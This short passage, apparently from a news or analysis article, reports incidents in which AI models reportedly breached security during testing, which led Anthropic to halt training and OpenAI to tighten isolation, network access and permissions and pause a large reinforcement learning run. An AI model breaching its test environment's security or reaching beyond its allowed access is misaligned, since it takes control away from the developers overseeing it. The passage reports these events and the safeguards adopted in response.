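The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the intergovernmental organisation's incident database, also lists a temporary halt in training and organisational changes at Anthropic. OpenAI announced in August that it was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement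 learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards.
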